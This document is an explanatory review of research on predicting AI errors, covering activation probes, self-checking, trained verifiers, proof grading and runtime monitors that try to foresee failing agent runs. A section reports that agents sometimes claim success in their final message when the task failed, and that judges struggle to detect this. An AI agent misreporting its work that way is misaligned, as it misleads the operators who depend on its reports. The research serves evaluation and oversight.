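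Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the gap appears for facts and not for maths because recalling a fact depends on what a particular model has stored, while any model can estimate a maths problem's difficulty from its text. Consistent with this, the factual advantage was absent in the early layers and grew from about a third of the way through the network, where other research locates the recall of facts. When they removed everything from the questions except names and nouns, the probes kept between 54% and 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets. This fits the earlier birth-year results, where the probe's score seemed to follow how famous the person was.

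The evidence for the negative result in maths comes mostly from the MATH dataset, which had over 2,500 disagreements for each pair of models. GSM1K, a set of school word problems, had at most 216.

The two studies are compatible. Xiao and colleagues tested on all questions, where agreement between models could hide a small private signal, so their results can't rule one out. They do show that a developer can build a good predictor without one. Ashuach and colleagues found such a signal, as Kadavath and colleagues had with two 12-billion-parameter models, but only before the base model answers. Their probes never read a finished answer, so their results don't show whether a model has any advantage in judging finished answers, where a stronger outside model did best.

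### Reading the output instead of the activations

An outside model may be able to recover the internal signal without seeing the activations. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave small models a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others had a single change that made it invalid, such as an added "not". Qwen3-0.6B answered yes every time, so its accuracy was 50%. But a probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

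Most of this knowledge was already available in the model's output, without a probe. Before answering, the model assigns one probability to "YES" and another to "NO". The margin between them tended to be higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones (AUROC 0.887), but it favoured "YES" for every conclusion, so the model never answered "NO". Moving the cut-off for answering "YES", a single number fitted on other logical structures, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

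The probe's lead over the margin shrank as the models got larger, from 0.076 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 0.010 for a 4-billion one and 0.008 for an 8-billion one. At the larger sizes, a customer who receives output probabilities but no activations is therefore at very little disadvantage. The probe was not completely redundant, though, since it was right about 63% of the 82 conclusions that the 4-billion model misjudged.

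Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions. For the 4-billion-parameter model under strict marking, a classifier that used ten features of the visible text, such as length and completeness, beat the probe by 0.947 to 0.818. These models often failed by writing fragments, which anyone reading the output can see. The experiments cover synthetic logic problems and models of at most 8 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to fluent wrong answers from a large model. But a probe, like ConfidNet, should have to beat the scores that are easiest to compute, and in this case those include one based on the text alone.

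### Judging its own answer

So far the predictors have mostly been probes or models trained for the job. The simplest method is to show a model its own answer and ask whether it is correct. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Gemma 3 27B on about 7,200 TriviaQA questions. The model rejected only 32% of its wrong answers (the catch rate) and 2% of its correct ones (the false alarm rate).

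Whether Gemma will flag a wrong answer is largely settled before it is asked to check. The researchers then trained a probe on the activations at the line break directly after the answer, which comes before that request. Among the wrong answers, the probe predicted which ones Gemma would later flag with an AUROC of at least 0.89, compared with 0.74 for Gemma's stated confidence.

But the probe predicts Gemma's verdict on an answer, not whether the answer is wrong. Even a probe that matched Gemma's verdicts perfectly would miss 68% of the errors.

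On a second attempt, Gemma replaced 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were correct. Neither its stated confidence nor its output probabilities helped predict which replacements were right. The probe predicted this with an AUROC of 0.614, and 0.774 in a repeat with Qwen 2.5 7B, so the activations hold some information about whether the model can fix a mistake. No outside model attempted the same prediction, so it is unclear whether this information is available only to the model itself.

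Gemma was also better at rejecting plausible wrong answers it had not written than at rejecting its own. That isn't a fair comparison, because a model's own wrong answers are the ones it had already rated most likely. A fair test would use the same wrong answers in both conditions.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, provides one. The benchmark plants an error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and lets the model continue. In the easiest case, the question is 1 + 1 and the planted answer is 3. Everything except the apparent author stays the same. Tsui measures what share of the model's ability to correct the error disappears when the error seems to be its own:

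blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in its own reply) / (share corrected in the user's message)

The average across 14 open models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in a user's message but only 42.7% of the same errors in its own reply, though it had the knowledge to correct nearly all of them.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of the blind spot without any training. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, since ordinary fine-tuning sets contain almost no examples of self-correction. Reasoning models learn from data with many such examples and had little or no blind spot, so the effect is probably much weaker in today's reasoning systems.

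Tests with planted errors exaggerate how much it helps to present an error to a model as someone else's. Tsui also collected real errors made by three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and showed them to the same models as if the user had made them. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of these errors. They were not asked to check for errors, and only a correct final answer counted, so a verifier that only had to flag the errors might catch more.

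Still, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 65% of the errors planted in school maths problems but only 12% of its own maths errors, even with olympiad problems left out. Passing an answer to a fresh copy of the same model prevents it from missing errors because it wrote them, but the copy has the same gaps in its knowledge. To catch most real errors, the checker needs knowledge that the base model lacks.

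## How well do trained verifiers catch errors in finished answers?

Verifiers are good at catching crude errors but bad at catching plausible-looking ones. Strong base models make few crude errors, so their mistakes are usually harder for a verifier to catch than a weak model's. In one comparison, the same verifier caught 68% of a weak model's errors and 17% of a strong one's. Verifiers built on late-2026 models do much better than 17% on research-level mathematics, but they still accept about a quarter of proofs that are only partly right.

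### Training a verifier

An outcome verifier learns to judge solutions from labels based only on their final answers. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a GPT-3 model write 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems in GSM8K. They then trained a second model to predict, from the problem and a solution, whether the solution's final answer was correct. For each new problem, they had the first model write 100 solutions and kept the one the verifier scored highest. This improved accuracy about as much as making the first model 30 times larger.

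The marks are imperfect, because a solution with two mistakes that cancel out still counts as correct. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that verifiers often rely on coarse signs of error instead of checking the work, because a large base model with a small verifier did much better than a small base model with a large verifier.

A step verifier scores each line of a solution. To train one, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected 800,000 human labels for the steps of 75,000 solutions by a model based on GPT-4. People marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and training used the labels only up to the first mistake. The researchers favoured solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their best verifier so far, since the verifier had to be mistaken about at least one step. The score for a whole solution is the probability that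 all its steps are correct:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The solution's score is the product of the verifier's probabilities that each step is correct. Ten steps at 0.97 each give a score of 0.74 and thirty give 0.40, so a long correct solution can score lower than a short doubtful one.

On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, choosing the best of 100 solutions with the step verifier gave the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome verifier and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two verifiers had different training data, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that trained both kinds of verifier on the same solutions. The advantage may not extend to harder problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites later work in which step verifiers typically failed to generalise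 beyond GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than general language models prompted to criticise each step.

A generative verifier writes out its reasoning about an answer and then gives a verdict. Any chat model can do this when prompted, and training can improve it. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) is an early paper on the approach. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that rewards the model only when its final verdict is right. Reasoning that correctly identifies the bad steps leads to the right verdict more often, so the rewards reinforce it. The model gets better at checking steps without labels for individual steps.

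Most of the recent evidence on verifiers comes from general models prompted to verify answers. It shows how well a developer can do without training a verifier. A trained verifier might do better on the material it was trained for.

### Soundness and completeness

In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) say a verifier makes a soundness error when it accepts an incorrect reasoning step and a completeness error when it rejects a correct one. The same terms apply to whole answers, where the soundness error rate is one minus the catch rate and the completeness error rate is the false alarm rate.

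Accepting a wrong step in a proof (a soundness error) is often worse than rejecting a good one (a completeness error), because the base model builds the rest of the proof on a wrong step but can replace a rejected one. This is a reason to make verifiers strict, but a developer who insists on a verifier that never accepts a mistake may end up with one that rejects a great deal of good work. Balcan and colleagues show that for some classes of verifier, allowing one more soundness error during learning can eliminate an arbitrarily large number of completeness errors.

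### Why stronger models' errors are harder to catch

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, each as both base model and verifier. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The 12 benchmarks contained 4,444 questions on maths, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Each model answered every question 64 times. Every verifier then judged eight of each model's answers to each question, four right and four wrong where possible, without seeing the correct answer.

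The researchers rated a question's difficulty by how often the 15 models got it right. Verifiers accepted more of the right answers on easier questions but did not consistently catch more of the wrong ones. This seems to be because a verifier often solves the question itself and compares its answer with the one given.

In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls in the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which have the colour Alice moved, so the answer is 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly, but GPT-4o, the verifier, calculated 1/5 and rejected the answer. On hard questions, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false alarms involved a mistake in its own solution.

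A verifier that accepts only answers matching its own can do worse than guessing. Suppose a logic question has three options and the verifier always picks the same wrong one. It rejects every right answer and accepts a wrong answer whenever the base model made the same choice, so it catches only about half of the errors. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its catch rate and the share of right answers it accepts, is about 25%, compared with 50% for guessing. Verifiers did fall below 50% on the hardest verbal reasoning questions.

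The strength of the base model mainly affected the catch rate, which was lower for stronger models. In maths, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. The comparison used only problems on which all 15 models made at least one error, so the strong model was not just failing on harder problems. The catch rate fell for nearly all the verifiers and in all three subjects, and the decline persisted with a 235-billion-parameter verifier and with two other prompts.

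Faulty answer keys may explain a little of why verifiers do worse at catching strong models' errors than weak models'. If the key is wrong, a strong model's correct answer counts as an error, and a verifier that accepts it loses credit. Weak models would more often get the same question wrong, so this would affect their results less.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to surface errors, which a reader can spot without solving the problem. For instance, Llama-3.1-8B had to find the probability that two random picks from the first six primes have an even sum. It correctly wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but later counted those sums as even and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B rejected the answer. A stronger model is more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so a verifier finds no inconsistency in the later steps.

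To test this account, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic factual or arithmetic mistakes, and missing final answers. The stronger the base model, the fewer of its wrong answers had such an error. This result fits the account, but it is only a correlation. A more direct test would take wrong answers from a single base model and compare how often verifiers catch those with and without such errors.

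A verifier's own problem-solving skill helped mostly on questions of medium difficulty, where balanced accuracy rose steadily with it. On hard maths problems, balanced accuracy levelled off. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of one group of hard problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 70% as verifiers. A model that can solve a problem may also still miss a subtle mistake in someone else's solution. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy differed by about 10 points.

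Even when Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B reasoned at length before each verdict, their catch rates were still lower for answers from stronger base models. However, they caught more errors on easier problems than on harder ones, which ordinary verifiers had not consistently done.

### How much checking improves the answers

A verifier's value depends on how often the base model is right. If p is that share, a is the share of right answers the verifier accepts and c is its catch rate, then

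share of accepted answers that are right = pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − c))

Take a base model that is right 60% of the time, with a verifier that accepts 90% of its right answers and catches 60% of its errors. Then replace it with a stronger base model that is right 90% of the time. The verifier now accepts 95% of the right answers but catches only 30% of the errors. For 1,000 answers from each:

| | Weaker base model | Stronger base model |
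|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 540 | 855 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 160 | 70 |
| Right answers rejected | 60 | 45 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 240 | 30 |
| Accepted answers that are right | 77% | 92% |

Checking improves the weaker model's answers by 17 points and the stronger model's by about 2. Some of this drop was inevitable, because the stronger model has only 10 points left to gain. But the gain would still have been about 5 points if the verifier had kept its original rates, so its lower catch rate accounts for the other 3 points of the drop.

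The rejections also become less useful, since 80% of the weaker model's rejected answers are wrong but only 40% of the stronger model's are.

The verifier gives the correct verdict on 78% of the weaker model's answers and 88.5% of the stronger model's, so overall accuracy makes the verifier look better even though its catch rate halved. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how often a verifier accepts the base model's actual errors. Multiplying that rate by the chance of an error gives the chance that an answer is both wrong and accepted. In the table, this falls from 16% to 7%, entirely because the stronger model makes fewer errors.

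The measured gains follow the same pattern. When GPT-4o verified answers to a set of fairly easy maths problems, the gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B narrowed from 10.3 points to 2.5 because the smaller model improved more. For strong base models, Zhou and colleagues found that verification added at most about 10 points and that GPT-4o did little better as a verifier than Qwen2.5-7B.

Using a more expensive model to check a cheap model's answers can still save money. On the same problems, Qwen3-4B was right 93.8% of the time alone and 95.4% with GPT-4o as its verifier, while GPT-4o alone was right 95.2% of the time. GPT-4o wrote an average of 193 tokens to verify an answer and 482 to produce one.

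### Checking mathematical proofs

A proof often has no final answer to check, so the verifier has to follow the argument. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four open models of 20 to 122 billion parameters. The models judged proofs of Olympiad-level problems that language models had written and human experts had graded. In most of the data, a proof counted as correct only if it scored 7 out of 7.

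Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small models rejected correct proofs about as often as the frontier models did, but they accepted flawed proofs more often, by 13.3 percentage points on average. They were also less consistent when judging the same proof three times. *SLMJury* (2026) similarly found that its three best small judges made roughly 60% to 65% of their mistakes by accepting wrong answers.

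Naik and colleagues describe two ways GPT-OSS-120B, one of the open models, missed errors. Sometimes it repeated the flawed argument and agreed with it. Other times it supplied the missing justification itself, then passed the proof as if it had been complete. One of their prompts uses this second tendency by telling the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

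A set of 12 such prompts found all but a few of the errors in 140 flawed proofs, counting an error as found if any prompt caught it. The strictest single prompt found 108. But some of the prompts rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. The final version therefore made 12 calls with a mix of general and specialised prompts, and accepted a proof if at least eight calls accepted it. On one dataset this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the level of the frontier models with one call each. Twelve calls to a small model may not be cheaper than one call to a large one.

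The wording of a prompt can affect accuracy more than the choice of model. A strict step-by-step prompt lowered the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort by 27.3 points because the model rejected so many correct proofs. That drop is more than twice the gap between the best and worst models.

Verifiers do worse when they have to give partial credit. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to six American Olympiad problems, and experts graded the 48 results from 0 to 7. The paper reports agreement as weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement and penalises large differences most. Agreement between two experts was 0.76. The models stayed below 0.70 in the main comparison when they had a reference solution and a marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without these aids. Even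 with the marking scheme, Gemini 3 Pro Preview's grades were on average more than a point too high.

People usually run verifiers on problems they don't have solutions to, so the test without a reference solution is closer to real use. But the sample is small, and planted errors may differ from the ones models make themselves.

The most recent test used real submissions to the Ramanujan Challenge, which invited people in July and August 2026 to use AI to prove eight previously unpublished results in number theory. Experts judged 54 of the 137 proofs correct, 30 partial and 53 seriously flawed. Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, then had Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna judge the same proofs.

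The paper reports that 7.1% of all verdicts wrongly called a proof correct. Many of the proofs really were correct, so that figure makes the verifiers look better than they were. As a share of the verdicts on flawed proofs, it is about 12%, for a catch rate of about 88%. The two kinds of flawed proof were very different:

| Expert verdict | Accepted as correct, plain prompt | Accepted as correct, with added checks |
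|---|---|---|
| Correct | 72% | 64% |
| Partial | 26% | 18% |
| Major issues | 4% | 3% |

The added checks ran any code that came with a proof, summarised the proof and the code separately, and listed conflicts between them. With these checks, the verifiers rejected more proofs, both correct and incorrect. The share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 80% to 84%, but the verifiers rejected 36% of the correct proofs, up from 28%.

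Without any checking, 39% of the proofs were correct, so the plain prompt alone doubled the share. The gain was much larger than in the earlier tests on strong base models, mainly because most of the submissions were flawed and many of the flaws were serious. The 26% for partial proofs is probably a better guide to how verifiers would do on a model that rarely makes serious mistakes.

One expert graded each part of a submission, with help from AI summaries and OpenAI's Codex, so the reference verdicts may contain some of the same mistakes that the verifiers make. The three verifiers were also not the strongest models available at the time.

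Using a different model as the verifier seems to help with proofs, as it did with factual answers. *TCS-BENCH* (2026) tested models on 300 research-level tasks in theoretical computer science. When Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted its own proof, its repeated verdicts were unanimous in 93.4% of cases, so asking it again reveals little. Critiques by a second model separated correct from incorrect proofs with an AUROC of 0.854 to 0.896. But an automated verifier decided which proofs counted as correct, so these figures partly measure agreement between models.

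### Checking finished agent work

An agent that books travel or edits files may report success in its final message when the task failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether language models can distinguish these false reports from true ones on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Across five judge models and many prompts, no AUROC exceeded 0.65. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the full task specification, which included information the agent didn't have, changed its AUROC from 0.640 to 0.632.

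The judges tended to treat a long, complex series of tool calls as evidence of a finished task, even if the calls had changed nothing. This is another case of the surface-error problem, since a failed run can include as many tool calls as a successful one. The judges named in these results date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

Frontier models from 2026 still make both kinds of error when they check agent work against a list of requirements. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined mistakes by models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The models sometimes accepted partial evidence as full compliance, which is a soundness error. They also sometimes failed good work for lacking something the list didn't include, such as particular wording.

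In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) get more information from a judge without training it. A judge that rates two runs from 1 to 5 will often give both a 5. But it might have put 60% of its probability on 5 and 40% on 4 for the first run, and 90% and 10% for the second. Weighting the ratings by those probabilities gives averages of 4.6 and 4.9, which breaks the tie. The method also uses a 20-point scale, repeats the evaluation and averages over several criteria.

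With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, ordinary scores tied in 26.7% of comparisons between runs on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks. The averaged scores never tied. They ranked the successful run above the failed one 77.5% of the time with 16 repeats, and using three criteria raised this to 78.3%. This percentage is similar to an AUROC, but compares only runs of the same task.

A method that breaks ties will sometimes pick the wrong run. On one database task, the ordinary judge preferred the correct run in 12 of 100 trials and tied in the other 88, so it never preferred the wrong one. The new method chose correctly in 77 trials and incorrectly in 23. That is still a clear improvement, because choosing at random in the 88 ties would have given about 56 correct choices in total.

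Better ranking led to modest gains in finished work. On Terminal-Bench V2, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.1% of single attempts, and using the verifier to choose among five attempts raised this to 86.5%. A perfect verifier would have reached 92.1%, so the method achieved a little over a third of the possible gain. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the verifier chose among attempts by three different models and raised the success rate from 76.1% to 78.2%. A perfect verifier would have reached 84.4%, so this was about a quarter of the possible gain. Kwok and colleagues call this a large portion of what was available, which seems generous. The method always picks an attempt, even when all of them have failed, so an operator who wants to reject bad work still has to set a threshold.

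Another approach is to have a model write a program that checks the result. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 19 models at this, and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 62.1 out of a possible 100. The programs were generally too strict. Depending on the model, they rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. On tasks that required changing the state of a system, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs rejected every solution designed to fool them but accepted only 23% of the valid ones.

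## Can a monitor tell early that an agent's run will fail?

A verifier checks an agent's work only after the operator has paid for the whole run. A runtime monitor could save much of that money by detecting a failing run early. But early monitors do little better than guessing when researchers compare successful and failed runs of the same task by the same agent. Published monitors often reach AUROCs of 0.85 or more, but most of that score comes from recognising hard tasks.

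### Learning from unfinished runs

An agent's late steps usually take more compute than its early ones, because the model processes a longer history each time. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* that failed runs also tend to go on longer than successful ones.

To train a monitor, researchers cut finished runs off at various points and label each fragment with the outcome of the whole run. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma et al., 2026) did this for 4,867 coding tasks. Its main monitor averages the scores of five fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models. Every three steps, starting at step 5, it reads the agent's last three actions and their results, and ends the run if the score is above a threshold. A long successful run therefore has many chances to trigger a false alarm, so *StopLoss* set the threshold using the highest score from each of a set of successful runs,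 such that at most 5% of those runs would be stopped.

These labels are crude because they count every fragment of a failed run as a failure, even when the agent spent thirty steps correctly finding the right file before writing a bad fix. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, had three frontier models look back over failed dialogues and agent runs and rate how relevant each turn was to the failure. On five datasets, the models rated only about 5% to 11% of turns highly relevant, and the first such turn came 59% to 84% of the way through on average. If those ratings are right, many failed runs contain little for a monitor to find in their first half.

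Wang and colleagues added more informative labels by replaying each run's commands, testing the half-finished code and recording the share of originally failing tests that now passed. They also trained their monitor, FailFast, on pairs of runs from the same task, one successful and one failed, at about the same stage, so it can't tell the two apart by recognising the task.

### Hard tasks and bad runs

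*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two tasks from the code of Django, a web framework. One agent attempted each task ten times and solved the easy one nine times and the hard one once.

A second predictor does not use any information from the run and gives every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, as a score. The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs of one failure and one success. In 81 pairs, the failure is from the hard task and the success is from the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In 18 pairs, both runs are from the same task and have the same score, so each pair counts as half. The predictor ranks the remaining pair incorrectly. Its AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100, or 0.900, but within each task it is 0.500.

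The 0.900 is a pooled AUROC, which compares runs from all tasks. Within-task AUROC compares only successes and failures of the same task by the same agent. The two are related by

pooled = w × within + (1 − w) × cross

where "cross" is the AUROC for pairs from different tasks or agents, and w is the share of pairs from the same task and agent. In the Django example, w is 0.18. If an agent attempts every task equally often, w can't be more than one divided by the number of tasks, so it is tiny in a real benchmark. With 500 tasks and ten attempts at each, it was 0.07%. If a monitor there went from guessing to perfect ranking within tasks and nothing else changed, its pooled AUROC would rise by only 0.0003.

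Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used four public collections of repeated runs. Three contain coding tasks, and the fourth, LiveClawBench, covers assistant tasks in ten domains. Only tasks with both successful and failed runs can contribute to within-task AUROC.

| Collection | Model running the agent | Runs | Tasks | Share with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Three Llama 3 models | 80,036 | 3,591 | 22.0% |
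| SWE-rebench | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 67,074 | 6,306 | 27.6% |
| LiveClawBench | 17 models | 6,834 | 134 | 21.9% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | Laguna-XS.2 | 5,000 | 500 | 40.6% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | Qwen3.6-35B | 5,000 | 500 | 34.8% |

More than 99.93% of the pairs behind the pooled scores compared different tasks or agents. On the SWE-agent runs, a monitor that used features such as message lengths, errors and repetition scored as follows:

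| Turns seen | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| None, but given the failure rate for that task and model | 0.945 | 0.500 |

On the SWE-rebench runs, which came from a stronger model, the within-task score stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from the second turn to the twentieth, while the pooled score was about 0.66.

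Monitors built by other researchers did no better early on. EarlyEval reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything, so it can only have been predicting from the task. After one step, its within-task score was 0.49 to 0.52. Automata, another monitor, has a published AUROC of 0.799 on SWE-agent runs. A rebuilt version scored 0.806 on complete runs, but its within-task score after one turn was 0.507. Overall, early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55 within tasks.

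Access to the agent's activations hardly helped. Linear probes averaged 0.509 within tasks for Qwen3.6-35B and 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2, and the Laguna data ruled out a true value of about 0.554 or more. The activations did almost perfectly reveal which code repository the agent was working in. That would help a probe recognise hard tasks, a concern that *It's the Problem, Not the Path* also raised about probes on reasoning models.

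*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. It scored each coding task by how many of 16 other models had failed it. This score predicted failure with a pooled AUROC of 0.92, compared with about 0.62 for monitors that read the first 20 steps of the run. Each model attempted each task only once, so the comparisons within a task were between different models. In these comparisons, knowing only which model was running gave an AUROC of 0.72, while the monitors managed 0.60 to 0.61. When the weaker model succeeded and the stronger one failed, the monitors' AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing, apparently because they had learned to recognise the weaker models.

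The two papers share an author, so they aren't fully independent. More importantly, neither tested a frontier model as the monitor. Liang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, which had an AUROC of 0.747 when it read short stretches of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs. But they used one run per task, so that score could also reflect Opus 5's ability to recognize hard tasks.

### When the signal appears

The within-task signal grows as a run continues. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues followed 63,657 SWE-agent runs that all lasted at least ten turns, and the within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. They used the same runs at every turn so that the increase could not come from longer runs being easier to judge.

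Strong agents' failures were harder to predict than weak agents'. On LiveClawBench, the within-task score was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. These figures are rough because there were only 1,000 same-task pairs across all 17 models, but the SWE-agent runs showed the same pattern. After ten turns, the score was 0.636 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.569 for the 405-billion-parameter one. This may be because a weak agent's loops and repeated failing commands are easy to see. Verifiers also had more trouble with strong models' answers, perhaps for the same reason.

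Failure is even harder to predict early for research agents that search the web. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The questions came from BrowseComp, whose answers are hard to find online, from its Chinese counterpart, and from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The agents stated their confidence at every step, and the researchers also computed scores from token probabilities.

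Confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through a run, no signal scored above 0.60, and none reached 0.70 even 90% of the way through. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway figure only to 0.62. These scores are pooled over tasks, so they may overstate how informative the signals are about a particular run.

The wording of the prompt could have caused some of this, because the agents had to estimate whether their next search would find something useful, not whether they would eventually answer correctly. However, two prompts about the final answer gave the same pattern in a smaller test with one model.

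Li and colleagues attribute much of the weakness of early predictions to path switching, when an agent gives up one line of search and starts another. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters with Nobel-winning pupils, and finally combined the clues to find him. Its confidence was 70% for the first search, which it soon abandoned, and 55% for the one that worked.

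The researchers detected switches by looking for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one in 87% of BrowseComp runs, averaging 8.5 per run. To check whether hard questions were causing both the switching and the weak signal, they divided GLM-4.7's BrowseComp questions into easy, medium and hard. Just before the last switch, the AUROC of the model's confidence was between 0.49 and 0.57 in all three groups. Five steps after the switch, it was between 0.74 and 0.82.

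This result supports the explanation, but an operator can't use it directly because nobody knows during a run which switch will be the last. The point five steps after the last switch is also closer to the end of the run, where confidence becomes more informative anyway.

On Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks, confidence halfway through a run predicted failure better, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 for three models. Agents changed approach in only half of their runs on these tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that commands leave lasting changes, so an early mistake is harder to recover from than a fruitless search. Differences in difficulty among the 89 tasks could also explain part of the result.

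Halfway through a run, a separate model watching it predicted failure somewhat better than the agent's own confidence did. GLM-5.1 looked for signs such as repeated failed searches in GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs and scored 0.680 at that point, against 0.560 for GLM-4.7's confidence. By the end of the run, GLM-4.7's confidence was the better predictor, scoring 0.933 against the monitor's 0.806.

Researchers can locate the halfway point of a run only after it has ended. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that cutting runs at a fraction of their length can inflate a monitor's score. Automata scored 0.630 when it read the first quarter of each run, but 0.566 when it read a similar number of turns from every run. A monitor can infer a run's length from the size of its first quarter, and runs of different lengths fail at different rates.

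### Monitors with good results

Several monitors have substantially reduced the computation that agents use. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict failure from the activations of three small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, while the models played a crafting game called TextCraft and shopped on a simulated website. After the first round of TextCraft, the probe for Qwen-2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.86. Using such probes to stop runs early saved up to 60.2% of generated tokens while keeping about 90% of the successful runs.

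*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) presents the strongest evidence that successful and failed runs of the same task differ. Its monitor, Precog-RM, embeds each action and result, and a small neural network combines these embeddings into a single point for the run. For each task, the monitor averages the points of some known successes and, separately, those of some known failures. It then scores a new run by which average is closer. On complete runs of unfamiliar tasks, its within-task AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.95.

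The four systems differ in what they compare, when they can act and what they have to learn from:

| Monitor | Compares runs of the same task? | When it can first act | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precog-RM, from Gill and colleagues | Yes | Any step, in its mid-run version | Known successes and failures at that task |
| StopLoss, from Liang and colleagues | No, it has one run per task and agent | Step 5 | Final outcomes |
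| Probes, from Ruan and colleagues | It has repeated runs but reports pooled scores | Round 1 | Final outcomes and activations |
| FailFast, from Wang and colleagues | Yes, in part of its training | Step 20 | Final outcomes and tests of half-finished code |

The results from StopLoss and the probes don't contradict the weak within-task scores. At step 5, StopLoss had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.65, about the same as the pooled scores of the early monitors whose within-task scores were near chance. Ruan and colleagues' TextCraft data contain eight runs of each of 100 tasks, so at most 1% of the pairs of runs behind the 0.86 score come from the same task. Their probes may still pick up something about the run, because the agents are small, and failures are easier to see in weak agents. A within-task score, which can be calculated from the existing repeated runs, would show whether they do.

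FailFast ignores the first 20 steps of runs that last at most 100, which fits the finding that the signal comes late. With a target false alarm rate of 5%, it saved 20.4% of the tokens used by Qwen3.6-27B. A rule that cut off runs based only on their step count saved 11.4%, more than half as much.

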